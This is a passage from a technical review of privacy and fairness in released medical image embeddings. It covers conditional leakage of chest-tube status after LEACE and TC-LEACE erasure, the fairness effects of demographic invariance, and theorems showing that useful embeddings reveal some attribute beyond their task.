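An attack that scores above 0.886 is therefore proof of conditional leakage, but a lower score is consistent with either leakage or no leakage. Suppose the hospital released a single number per image: −1 for a pneumothorax without a tube, 1 for a tube without a pneumothorax, and 0 for both or neither. An attacker who sees only this number can reach an AUROC of at most 0.61, because most images with a tube have the same value as the 15,871 images with neither. But an attacker who also knows the diagnosis can identify every image with a tube.

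### Separate data for the eraser and the attacker

He and colleagues divided the images into five parts by patient and used each part in turn as test data. Each time, they assigned 80% of the remaining patients to the custodian and 20% to the attacker. They fitted the eraser and trained pneumothorax classifiers on data from the custodian's patients. The attacker trained on erased embeddings of its own 20% and tried to detect tubes in the test data. Its position was much like that of a clinic that knows which of its own patients had a tube.

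The attacker had two versions, each using logistic regression or an MLP, whichever did better on validation patients. One received only the embedding, as in most audits. The other also received the true diagnosis, and He and colleagues computed its AUROC separately for images with and without pneumothorax. They then averaged the two AUROCs, weighting each by the number of pairs in its group with one image that showed a tube and one that didn't. This conditional AUROC is 0.5 on average if there is no conditional leakage.

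To find out how high the conditional AUROC could go by chance, they shuffled the tube labels among the attacker's patients with the same diagnosis and retrained the attacker. After 20 runs, they set the threshold for a real leak at 0.578.

They also fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main experiment. This offers less protection for CANDID-PTX, because they had already explored that dataset and based one of the three hypotheses on what they saw. The results supported all three hypotheses, with p-values of at most 0.003 after correction for multiple tests.

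### Two reassuring results and a third

One common audit is to train and test a linear probe on the same data used to fit the eraser. After LEACE, the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 in every run, because LEACE guarantees that result on the data used to fit it.

The second common audit compares the attacker's score with a ceiling set by what the task label reveals. The attacker who saw only the embedding scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so this audit detected no leakage beyond the diagnosis either.

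Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on this comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained an encoder to send images of faces over a noisy channel so that the receiver could detect smiles but not learn a person's sex. An attacker identified sex with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achieved by guessing from the smile label alone. They concluded that the embedding revealed no more than the predicted smile. However, the attack on an encoder with no privacy protection scored 56.9%, which also passes the test. The unprotected encoder may have leaked very little, but the comparison can't establish that.

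On the radiograph embeddings, the attacker who knew the diagnosis had a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the embeddings still leaked information about who had been treated among patients with the same diagnosis. The table also includes TC-LEACE, a modified eraser that He and colleagues designed for this problem.

| AUROC with RAD-DINO | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
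| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE failed to hide the treatment, leaving the attacker almost three quarters of its original advantage over guessing within a diagnosis (0.271 out of 0.370). Most of what remains is available only to the MLP, which LEACE was never meant to stop, but logistic regression still reached 0.606. The embeddings also became much less useful for the permitted task, as a recipient's linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

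The other two encoders leaked as well. The conditional AUROC after LEACE was 0.671 for DINOv2 and 0.648 for BiomedCLIP, but the procedure for choosing the attacker sometimes picked logistic regression when the MLP would have done better. The MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

LEACE gives patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding overall. To stop linear attacks by someone who knows the diagnosis, the means would also have to be equal within each diagnosis. He et al. proved that if the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, an embedding that meets both conditions can't keep a linear task signal.

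The proof needs only averages. Take any linear score of the embedding, and let its average be $g_1$ for patients with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ for the rest. Suppose the embedding is guarded within each diagnosis, so that these averages are the same with or without a tube. Since 88.1% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, their average score is

$$0.881\,g_1 + 0.119\,g_0$$

For images without a tube it is

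$$0.109\,g_1 + 0.891\,g_0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $0.77\,(g_1-g_0)$. If the embedding is also guarded overall, this difference must be zero, so $g_1 = g_0$ and the score has the same average for sick and healthy patients. This is true of every linear score, so the embedding has no linear signal about pneumothorax left. The same argument works for an association of any nonzero strength $\beta$ in place of 0.77.

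A small example shows what happens when LEACE enforces the overall condition anyway. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first averages 1 with a pneumothorax and 0 without, and the second averages 1 with a tube and 0 without. Images with a tube then differ from the others by (0.77, 1) on average. LEACE maps this direction to zero, so every remaining linear score is a multiple of $x_1 - 0.77x_2$, which has these averages:

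| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

The average scores for images with and without a tube are now equal, at about 0.11. But within each diagnosis, a tube lowers the score by 0.77, so an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still use the score to infer whether a tube is present. A treated pneumothorax, at 0.23, also now scores closer to a healthy lung than to an untreated pneumothorax.

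The radiographs showed the same pattern. With the original embeddings, the linear classifier distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube at an AUROC of about 0.95. The AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces was 0.89, presumably because the classifier had no tube to help it. After LEACE, the AUROC fell to 0.61 for treated cases and 0.81 for untreated ones. About 73% of the linear classifier's total loss in AUROC came from comparisons between images that differed in tube status. The MLP's AUROC fell by only 0.021 because it could still use nonlinear traces of the diagnosis.

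The conflict remains with a stronger eraser or one that preserves the task signal. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, keeps the embedding's covariance with the diagnosis, so it necessarily leaves linear information about the tube within at least one diagnosis. The nonlinear erasers are designed to make the whole distribution independent of $S$. The proof then applies to the probability that a score falls in any given range instead of to its average. If an embedding were independent of the tube both overall and within each diagnosis, even an MLP could extract no information about the diagnosis from it.

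Conditional leakage can also occur without any correlation. The eraser described earlier gave one output for sick men and healthy women and another for everyone else. This hid sex overall, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can work out the patient's sex from the output.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) drops the overall condition and enforces the other one. The custodian computes the difference between the mean embeddings of radiographs with and without a tube, once among patients with a pneumothorax and once among the rest. TC-LEACE then maps both differences to zero while changing the embeddings as little as possible, using the same whitening steps as LEACE.

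In the example with two numbers, both differences are (0, 1), so TC-LEACE keeps the first number and removes the information in the second. A linear classifier can still find every pneumothorax it could find from the first number alone. Its average score will be higher for patients with a tube, but only because more of them have a pneumothorax. Within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same average score, which is a linear version of a fairness rule called equalized odds.

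The custodian needs both labels to fit TC-LEACE but can then apply the same matrix to new patients without either label. Eid and colleagues also erased within task labels, but they fitted a separate LEACE matrix for each one, so their receiver has to predict the task label to choose a matrix.

On the radiographs, TC-LEACE raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865, recovering 76% of the drop LEACE had caused. Some of this gain could come from the classifier using tubes as a shortcut again. But the classifier also improved on comparisons between images without tubes, from 0.81 to 0.85, so the shortcut can't explain all of it.

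TC-LEACE left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. The conditional AUROC was 0.767 after TC-LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.021 to 0.014. TC-LEACE's advantage is that it damages the permitted task less. An auditor who ran only the attack without the diagnosis would have preferred LEACE, because that attack scored 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE.

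Logistic regression did slightly better within diagnoses after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, although TC-LEACE is meant to stop this kind of attack. The whole increase came from patients without a pneumothorax. TC-LEACE estimated a 768-dimensional mean from only about 100 images with a tube in that group, so the direction it deleted was rather inaccurate.

He and colleagues checked this by fitting the erasers to the embeddings they were going to release, still without using the attacker's data. After LEACE, logistic regression scored 0.564 on radiographs without a pneumothorax and 0.530 on those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The small leak after LEACE is expected from the proof, since LEACE's overall guarantee held exactly on these embeddings. An MLP still reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. Fitting the eraser to the release may therefore be worthwhile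 for a custodian who has all the labels, though He and colleagues didn't measure how this affected the pneumothorax classifiers.

### How orthogonalization made the leak worse

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed another way to clean chest X-ray embeddings. The custodian uses linear regression to predict each number in the embedding from the patient's protected attributes, such as age, sex and race, and subtracts the prediction. In their test on Google's embeddings of the Boston archive, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. They used only linear probes and tested for the attribute across the whole population.

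When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, the MLP attacker's conditional AUROC rose above its level on the original embeddings:

| Encoder | Original | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The original figure for RAD-DINO differs slightly from the earlier one because the attacker here is always an MLP.

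Orthogonalization can create a leak where there was none. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 1 with a pneumothorax and 0 without, and contains nothing else about the tube. The average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others. The regression attributes this difference to the tube, so the custodian subtracts 0.77 more from the embeddings of images with a tube than from the others. Apart from a constant, images without a tube are now 1 with a pneumothorax and 0 without, while images with a tube are 0.23 and −0.77. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell whether there is a tube. In this example, the diagnosis isn't even needed, because all four values are different.

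LEACE can't add information in this way because it computes its output from the embedding alone, so an attacker with the original embedding could have done the same calculation. Orthogonalization uses each patient's true tube status as well as the embedding, and the correction leaves a trace of that status. The same risk applies to the version of LEACE that uses every patient's label to make a smaller change.

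### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of medical labels has only one level of association, so He and colleagues tested others using CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. One attribute served as the task and another as the fact to hide. They chose 100 pairs in advance, and 85 had enough images of every combination. The association ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. They explored the data on 20% of the people and set aside the other 80% until the main experiment, which makes this a cleaner test than the one on radiographs.

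The four encoders, CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, were trained on general images in different ways. After LEACE, a linear attacker without the task label had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people across the encoders. The conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, and LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage. For most of these pairs, the main problem was that an MLP could recover information that a linear eraser left behind, rather than the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness.

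They had also predicted that the gap between the ordinary and the conditional audit would grow with the strength of the association, and it did. But the gap averaged only about 0.003 over all pairs, compared with 0.033 for the radiographs, so it matters mostly when the association is strong.

He and colleagues estimated how much performance linear classifiers would lose after erasure, using only the original embeddings. They based the estimate on the association and on how well a classifier separated the task labels among people with the same hidden attribute. For comparisons between people who differed in the hidden attribute, the estimate was off by about 0.003 on average. On the radiographs, the estimated loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128, close enough for a custodian to foresee the loss before erasing anything.

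The failed hypothesis was that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all 85 pairs. The loss did fall, from between 0.011 and 0.014 with LEACE to between 0.004 and 0.007 with TC-LEACE. The p-values for the four encoders were between 0.014 and 0.039, low enough to look significant in isolation, but correcting for the twelve planned tests raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109. A flaw in the analysis plan also made almost two thirds of the 1,000 bootstrap samples unusable for this test.

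The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on how strongly the attribute and the task are associated, which is not visible in the average over all pairs. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss in task performance. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. A custodian therefore has little reason to prefer TC-LEACE if the attribute and the task are almost unrelated. TC-LEACE did not noticeably increase conditional leakage for any of the four encoders, as the other half of the hypothesis predicted.

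### One medical pair and 34 images

The evidence from a realistic release covers one hospital, one diagnosis and one sensitive attribute. The attributes in CelebA aren't particularly sensitive, and all the labels in both experiments have only two values.

Each test fold of the radiographs had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Pairing these with the 3,174 images that show neither gives about 108,000 comparisons, while the images with a pneumothorax give about 98,000. So slightly more than half of the weight in the conditional AUROC depends on 34 images per fold. The attacker's validation data had between one and nine such images, too few to choose the best attacker by its conditional score, so He and colleagues had to use its overall score. The reported intervals account for variation from the choice of test patients but not from retraining the attackers.

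*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes a larger set of 6,258 radiographs of patients lying on their backs, including 627 with a tube but no pneumothorax. The association in this set is weaker, at about 0.55, which lowers the imputation ceiling from 0.886 to 0.77. An attack with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore pass the label-only comparison in Dunedin but fail it in this set, so each custodian has to compute the ceiling from its own patients.

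He and colleagues tested only linear erasers and don't offer a nonlinear one that works within each diagnosis. The hospital would still have to depend on access restrictions and data use agreements to protect against an attacker who uses an MLP.

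## Whether encoded attributes make downstream decisions unfair

A hospital that shares embeddings also has to consider that a recipient's classifier may miss disease more often in Black patients than in White ones. A probe can't show whether this will happen, because a classifier may ignore information that a probe can find. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the amount of fluid in the lungs and one for the patient's sex. A probe for sex would always be right, but a pneumonia classifier that gives the second number a weight of zero would make the same decision for a man and a woman with the same amount of fluid. To find out whether decisions depend on an attribute, researchers have to change how much information about it the embedding contains and check whether the decisions change.

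### Early evidence of demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that helps a classifier on its training data because of a correlation with no medical basis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, which became a *Nature Medicine* paper in 2024, looked for demographic shortcuts in 3,456 networks trained on the Boston archive. They froze the networks, probed them for age, race and sex, and compared the probes' scores with the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more clearly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy radiographs and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax.

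This is still only a correlation between networks trained with different settings, and a setting that changes the encoding may change other things too.

Yang and colleagues also tried methods such as adversarial debiasing, which closed much of the gap on other Boston patients with little loss of accuracy. But the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. A network trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy about equally often there, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. The networks that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, as one would expect if the others relied on correlations that hold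 only locally.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown and colleagues deliberately varied how strongly networks encoded a sensitive attribute. They trained the networks to predict the attribute along with a disease, changed the weight given to the attribute task, and checked whether the fairness gap changed with it. If it did, a shortcut was a likely cause. In some cases it didn't, so the unfairness must have had another source. Kim and colleagues point out that the test was not used to compare the size of shortcuts across many attributes. Later experiments made this comparison on frozen embeddings, and their results make it hard to argue for a simple link between encoding and unfairness.

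### Removing an attribute from frozen embeddings

Kim and colleagues found that diagnosis hardly depends on the linear trace of race, as with sex. Removing the trace that separates Black from White patients lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. The effect of removing an attribute depended more on how strongly the attribute was associated with the disease than on how easily a probe could predict it. They measured this association with the odds ratio. If 40% of patients with heart failure have fluid around the lungs and 20% of those without it do, the odds are 0.4/0.6 and 0.2/0.8, and their ratio is about 2.7. The strength of the association explained about half of the variation in how much removal hurt diagnosis, and the choice of encoder explained almost none.

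The classifiers still performed unequally. Across nine encoders, the AUROC for the best-served of four racial groups was on average 0.069 higher than for the worst-served. On the six encoders used for the removal test, removing the linear trace of race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing the traces of heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, widened it to 0.079. So the gap didn't come from a linear classifier using the encoded race information. A nonlinear classifier could still use it, since an MLP predicted race with an AUROC of 0.91 even after the linear trace was removed.

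Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment seems to contradict this. Classifiers had called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, and erasure narrowed that gap. It narrowed the gap a lot with BiomedCLIP but less with RAD-DINO, where it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 percentage points. With BiomedCLIP, however, sick patients over 80 went from being 2.7 points less likely than the largest group to be called healthy to being 3.5 points more likely.

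The two studies measured different things. Suppose a classifier flags anyone who scores above 6. In one group, two sick patients score 7 and 9 and two healthy patients score 3 and 5. In another group every score is 2 points lower, so the sick patients score 5 and 7 and the healthy ones 1 and 3. The classifier ranks patients perfectly within each group (an AUROC of 1), but it misses half of the sick patients in the second group. A classifier that has learned that young people are rarely ill could lower all their scores in this way. Erasing age would remove some of that shift without changing the AUROC within any age group, so Kim and colleagues' measure would not show the benefit.

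### How much of a gap is chance

It helps to check whether a performance gap between groups could be due to sampling error before looking for its cause. The gap is usually measured as the best group's performance minus the worst group's. This difference can't be negative, so even a classifier that performs equally well for every group will show a gap in a finite sample. If five groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.015, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by 2.33 × 0.015 ≈ 0.035 on average.

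In *FRAME*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) calculated this chance gap for real data. Their full study covered 36 encoders and 702,206 radiographs, skin images and eye scans. For the main analysis, they trained linear classifiers for 13 findings on ten frozen encoders and tested them on 125,992 chest radiographs. They then simulated classifiers that were equally good for every group, using the real group sizes. The median race gap was 0.082, and chance accounted for a median of 41% of the gap. For age, the medians were 0.066 and 22%. The race gap was significantly larger than chance would produce in 79 of 130 combinations of encoder and finding, and the age gap in 116.

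The same calculation was applied to 89 gaps from nine published studies. Of the 53 gaps in error rates at a fixed cutoff, 40 were larger than expected by chance. One of these was the well-known finding that classifiers underdiagnose some groups defined by race and sex, where the gap was 0.122 and the gap expected by chance was 0.017. Only one of the 36 gaps in AUROC was larger than expected by chance. However, 20 of those 36 came from a study that had already concluded there was no increase in discrimination, so the result doesn't overturn 35 claims of bias.

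Lotfinia and colleagues then changed the embeddings to see what would affect the race gap. In one experiment, they chose a random direction unrelated to the disease and shifted the largest racial group's embeddings one way along it and the other groups' embeddings the opposite way. On RAD-DINO, the AUROC of a linear probe for race rose from 0.866 to 0.942, and the gap in diagnostic AUROC stayed at 0.077. In another, they deleted up to 256 directions useful for diagnosis, but only from the embeddings of the smaller groups. This raised the gap to 0.118. The same deletion had no effect on a second encoder, apparently because enough diagnostic information remained in other directions.

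The first result is less surprising than it looks, because adding the same amount to every embedding in a group can't change the order of that group's scores under a fixed linear classifier, and so can't change its AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues retrained the classifier after each shift, which could have changed the order, but retraining made no noticeable difference. The experiment shows that making race easier to predict doesn't by itself widen the gap in AUROC. Decisions could still become unfair, because a shift in one group's scores can cause missed patients, as it did in the example with a cutoff of 6. The second experiment made the embeddings worse for the smaller groups, so a wider gap was to be expected, and it doesn't show whether ordinary training does anything similar.

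Interventions gave similar results. LEACE reduced the race gap in AUROC by a median of 0.012, about as much as retraining an encoder from a different random seed changed it, and lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.030. Giving each racial group its own cutoff did not change the gap in AUROC, but it reduced the gap in sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) by 0.075, from a median of 0.177. Training encoders on images paired with reports, instead of images alone, raised the AUROC of the worst-served group by about 0.05, more than any method designed for fairness.

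The race results have a serious weakness because four of the six sources of radiographs don't record race. The researchers put all patients from those four sources in an "Other" category, where their radiographs make up 52,038 of 68,521 test images, so part of the race gap is a gap between hospitals.

### Two definitions of a fair decision

Whether hiding an attribute helps also depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires a classifier to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires it to detect the same share of sick patients in every group and to wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones.

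The two conflict when a disease is more common in one group. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of the two groups that have the disease, known as base rates. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, flagging a share $t$ of sick patients and a share $f$ of healthy ones in both groups. It flags $\pi_0 t+(1-\pi_0)f$ of the first group, and the corresponding share of the second, so the difference is

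$$(\pi_0-\pi_1)(t-f)$$

If the base rates in two groups are 30% and 10%, and a classifier flags 90% of sick and 10% of healthy patients in each group, the groups' flag rates differ by 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percentage points. The flag rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the classifier flags healthy people as often as sick ones. By the same algebra, the chest-tube embeddings could not be guarded both overall and within each diagnosis.

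Demographic parity also forces a classifier to make mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of each group that it flags, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ its error rates. In the first group, $p-\pi_0$ equals the share of patients it wrongly flags minus the share it misses. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it must be at least $|p-\pi_0|$. The same is true of the second group, and therefore

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|p-\pi_0|+|p-\pi_1|\;\ge\;|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

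If 30% of patients in one group and 10% in another are sick, a model that flags the same share of both groups will have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points. Flagging 20% of each group gives an error rate of at least 10% in both. Flagging 10% of each could produce no errors in the second group, but it would miss at least two thirds of the sick patients in the first.

If an embedding has the same distribution in every group, any classifier that uses nothing else satisfies demographic parity. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give breast cancer as an example of why that may be undesirable, since a classifier should not diagnose it equally often in men and women. They also show that the problem grows with the number of things an embedding can predict. Suppose a condition affects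 30% of one group and 50% of another equally large group. Knowing only whether a person has the condition, one can guess their group correctly 60% of the time. With ten independent conditions at those rates, the figure is about 74%. A reusable embedding that supports accurate diagnosis of all ten must reveal at least that much about group membership.

### What invariance did to real classifiers

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested these arguments on five tables of personal data and two diagnoses in the CheXpert chest radiographs. In the tables, they widened the differences in base rates by removing half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group that already had fewer. In CheXpert, they removed half of the women with the disease. They then trained encoders to give the embeddings the same distribution in each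 group, either overall or within each task label, and compared these encoders with ordinarily trained ones. Their main method for both kinds of data was fair normalizing flows, an existing technique for matching distributions. They probed the embeddings with logistic regression, decision trees and three MLPs, and kept the best score.

The table gives averages over three training runs, with half of the positive cases removed. The last two columns are differences between groups, so 0 is best.

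| Data | Invariance | Task AUROC | Best probe's AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema (X-ray) | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema (X-ray) | Overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
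| Edema (X-ray) | Within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | None | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | Overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | Within each label | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, overall invariance nearly achieved demographic parity, but it made the classifier much worse and its error rates far less equal. Invariance within each label kept almost all the accuracy and made the error rates slightly more equal. It left most of the parity gap in place, as expected when the base rates differ.

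Overall invariance did not cause the same harm on the radiographs. It lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and halved the equalized odds gap. One likely reason is that the parity gap was already 0.15 or less, so there was less to equalize. Another is that the method left some information about sex in place, since a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC above 0.6. Across all seven tasks, overall invariance widened the equalized odds gap in four and narrowed it in three. The levels of invariance that current methods reach therefore don't always cause harm, although a conflict is mathematically guaranteed once invariance is exact. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because the methods in those studies left demographic information behind.

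Both kinds of invariance widened the gap between men and women in how often positive predictions on radiographs were correct. With ordinary training, the share of patients flagged for edema who had it differed by 8 percentage points between the sexes. The difference was 16 points with overall invariance and 13 with invariance within each label. A doctor who trusts every flag equally would be wrong more often for one sex.

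Invariance within each label also holds up better when a disease becomes more common in one group. The embeddings of sick patients and of healthy patients each keep their distribution, and only the proportion of the two changes. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them on increasingly unequal data. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with overall invariance, while the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03 with invariance within each label. This protection assumes that the disease looks the same in the new population.

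One label can also cover very different patients. If women with a disease tend to reach the hospital later than men, the women will have more severe disease on average. To make the two distributions match, the encoder must give a severely ill woman the same embedding as a moderately ill man, which would mislead a recipient who wants to predict severity.

### When hiding an attribute can help

Hiding an attribute is easier to justify when the training data has a bias that data from the next hospital doesn't. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that if new patients come from the same distribution as the training data, hiding an attribute can't remove information that ordinary training would have kept without losing something useful for the task. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only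 what helps to predict the label, so any of that information the method removes would have been just as useful for the new patients.

That assumption fits a network trained for one diagnosis better than it fits a foundation model. Song and Shmatikov's face networks kept information about race that their task didn't require, and Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of sex from chest X-ray embeddings with almost no loss of performance. A custodian may therefore be able to remove some attributes without harm even when the population stays the same.

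Jones and colleagues also ran 660 training runs on chest radiographs, skin images and retinal photographs. They biased the training data against one group by leaving out some of its cases, altering its images or corrupting its labels, then tested the networks on unaltered data. Adversarial debiasing improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group mainly when the images had been altered and the attribute was easy to predict. When the attribute was hard to predict, debiasing made the networks worse for both groups, perhaps because signs of the attribute were mixed up with signs of the disease. Clear encoding can therefore be a reason to expect debiasing to work, even though auditors who looked only at probe scores would count it as a problem.

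A custodian who doesn't know the recipients' tasks also can't assume that embeddings made fair for one task will be fair for others. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) took embeddings made fair using one label and tested them on tasks with other labels. On health records, these embeddings had larger parity gaps than ordinary embeddings on some tasks that were only weakly related to the original label. Invariance within each label has the same limitation in principle, because its guarantee covers only the label used in training.

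### Why privacy is a separate concern

None of these experiments makes an embedding safe from an attacker, who can use an attribute without the recipient's classifier. Decisions can even be fair while the leak gets worse. On the Dutch data, overall invariance reduced the best probe's AUROC to 0.52, close to chance. But among people with the same task label, a probe could still reach 0.79, slightly more than the 0.77 it reached after ordinary training. An attacker who knows the label could exploit this conditional leakage. Invariance within each label reduced that figure to 0.56, but an attacker who doesn't know the label could still reach 0.68, because the label itself is correlated with the attribute.

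Separate cutoffs for each group don't protect privacy either. They leave the embeddings unchanged, and the recipient has to know each patient's group to apply the right cutoff, so a hospital that wanted to hide race would have to disclose it.

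## What can be proved for unknown attributes and unknown users

A custodian can't test for every fact a stranger might want to infer or train every classifier a recipient might use, but a proof could cover them all. Researchers have proved that a useful embedding almost always reveals something besides its task, though not necessarily anything that matters. For one named attribute, they can also prove a limit on how well any classifier could infer it, but so far mainly for embeddings much simpler than a hospital's.

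### Revealing nothing beyond the task

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that each program should get only the access it needs. Several researchers have suggested applying this principle to embeddings, so that an embedding contains only what the task requires. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) were the first to define this idea precisely, and they studied when an embedding can satisfy it.

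Leakage here is the factor by which the embedding multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute correctly. Suppose the largest of several insurers covers 30% of patients. An attacker who always names that insurer is right 30% of the time. If the embedding raises this to 45%, the leakage is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5. Leakage is calculated for the best possible attacker, so it doesn't depend on the choice of probe. An attribute can be anything that depends on the input, even if the dependence is partly random, and the principle limits leakage for all attributes at once.

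The simplest version of this demand conflicts with the task itself. If an embedding raises the accuracy of a diagnosis from 50% to 90%, the gain for the diagnosis is already 1.8. Exempting the diagnosis doesn't help, because an attribute that differs from it in one patient in a million would have almost the same gain. Stadler and colleagues therefore give the attacker the true label $Y$ and count only what the embedding $E$ adds:

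$$\text{gain}(S)=\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } E \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Y]}$$

The gain's denominator is the success of imputation, so the gain measures conditional leakage. If the input determines the label exactly, a custodian can keep the gain at 1 for every attribute by releasing only the label. This satisfies the principle, but a recipient could hardly reuse the label for another task.

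### Why some attribute must leak

The main theorem assumes that no label is certain, so every image leaves at least a small chance of every diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic when experts make labelling errors or the label is a matter of judgment. Under this assumption, the attacker's largest gain over all attributes is at least as large as the gain for the task. For example, if the embedding raises task accuracy from 50% to 90%, there is some attribute for which it multiplies the attacker's success by at least 1.8, even though the attacker already knows the diagnosis. This holds for any encoder, however its developers trained it and whether or not they applied an eraser afterwards.

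The proof uses a known formula for the largest gain that any attribute can have when the attacker doesn't know the label:

$$G=\sum_{e}\max_{x}\Pr(E=e\mid X=x)$$

For each possible embedding $e$, the formula takes the highest probability that any input $x$ produces it, then adds up these probabilities. If the probability of each embedding is the same for every input, the embedding reveals nothing about the input and $G$ is 1. If the encoder has no randomness, $G$ is the number of different embeddings it can produce.

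The diagnosis is one of the attributes the formula covers, so $G$ must be at least 1.8. Telling the attacker the diagnosis does not change $G$. It could reduce $G$ only by ruling out some of the inputs over which the maximum is taken, and by assumption every input is possible with every diagnosis.

For example, the leaking attribute could be whether a patient has a pneumothorax. Suppose there are 1,000 possible radiographs, all equally common. The chance of a pneumothorax is 90% for 500 of them and 10% for the rest, and the embedding is a single bit that indicates which half a radiograph belongs to. A recipient can get 90% of diagnoses right with the embedding, compared with 50% without it. $G$ is 2 because there are two possible embeddings.

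Now consider only the patients with a pneumothorax, 90% of whom have radiographs from the first half. Give each of those patients a random number from 1 to 9. The combination of radiograph and number has 500 × 9 + 500 = 5,000 possible values, all equally likely. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can name the right combination one time in 5,000. With the embedding, the attacker also knows the half, which leaves 4,500 values for 90% of the patients and 500 for the rest:

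$$0.9\times\frac{1}{4500}+0.1\times\frac{1}{500}=\frac{2}{5000}$$

The embedding has doubled the attacker's chance. For patients without a pneumothorax, the same construction works with the two halves swapped.

### Whether the leak matters

An obvious objection is that nobody would mind this leak, because the attribute in the example consists partly of a random number unrelated to the patient, and the attacker's chance rises only from 0.02% to 0.04%. The attribute becomes even more artificial when diagnoses are more certain. If the chances were 99.99% and 0.01% instead of 90% and 10%, the construction would need 5 million values. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that an embedding reveals nothing beyond its task, but it is not evidence that any particular embedding reveals race or the presence of a chest tube.

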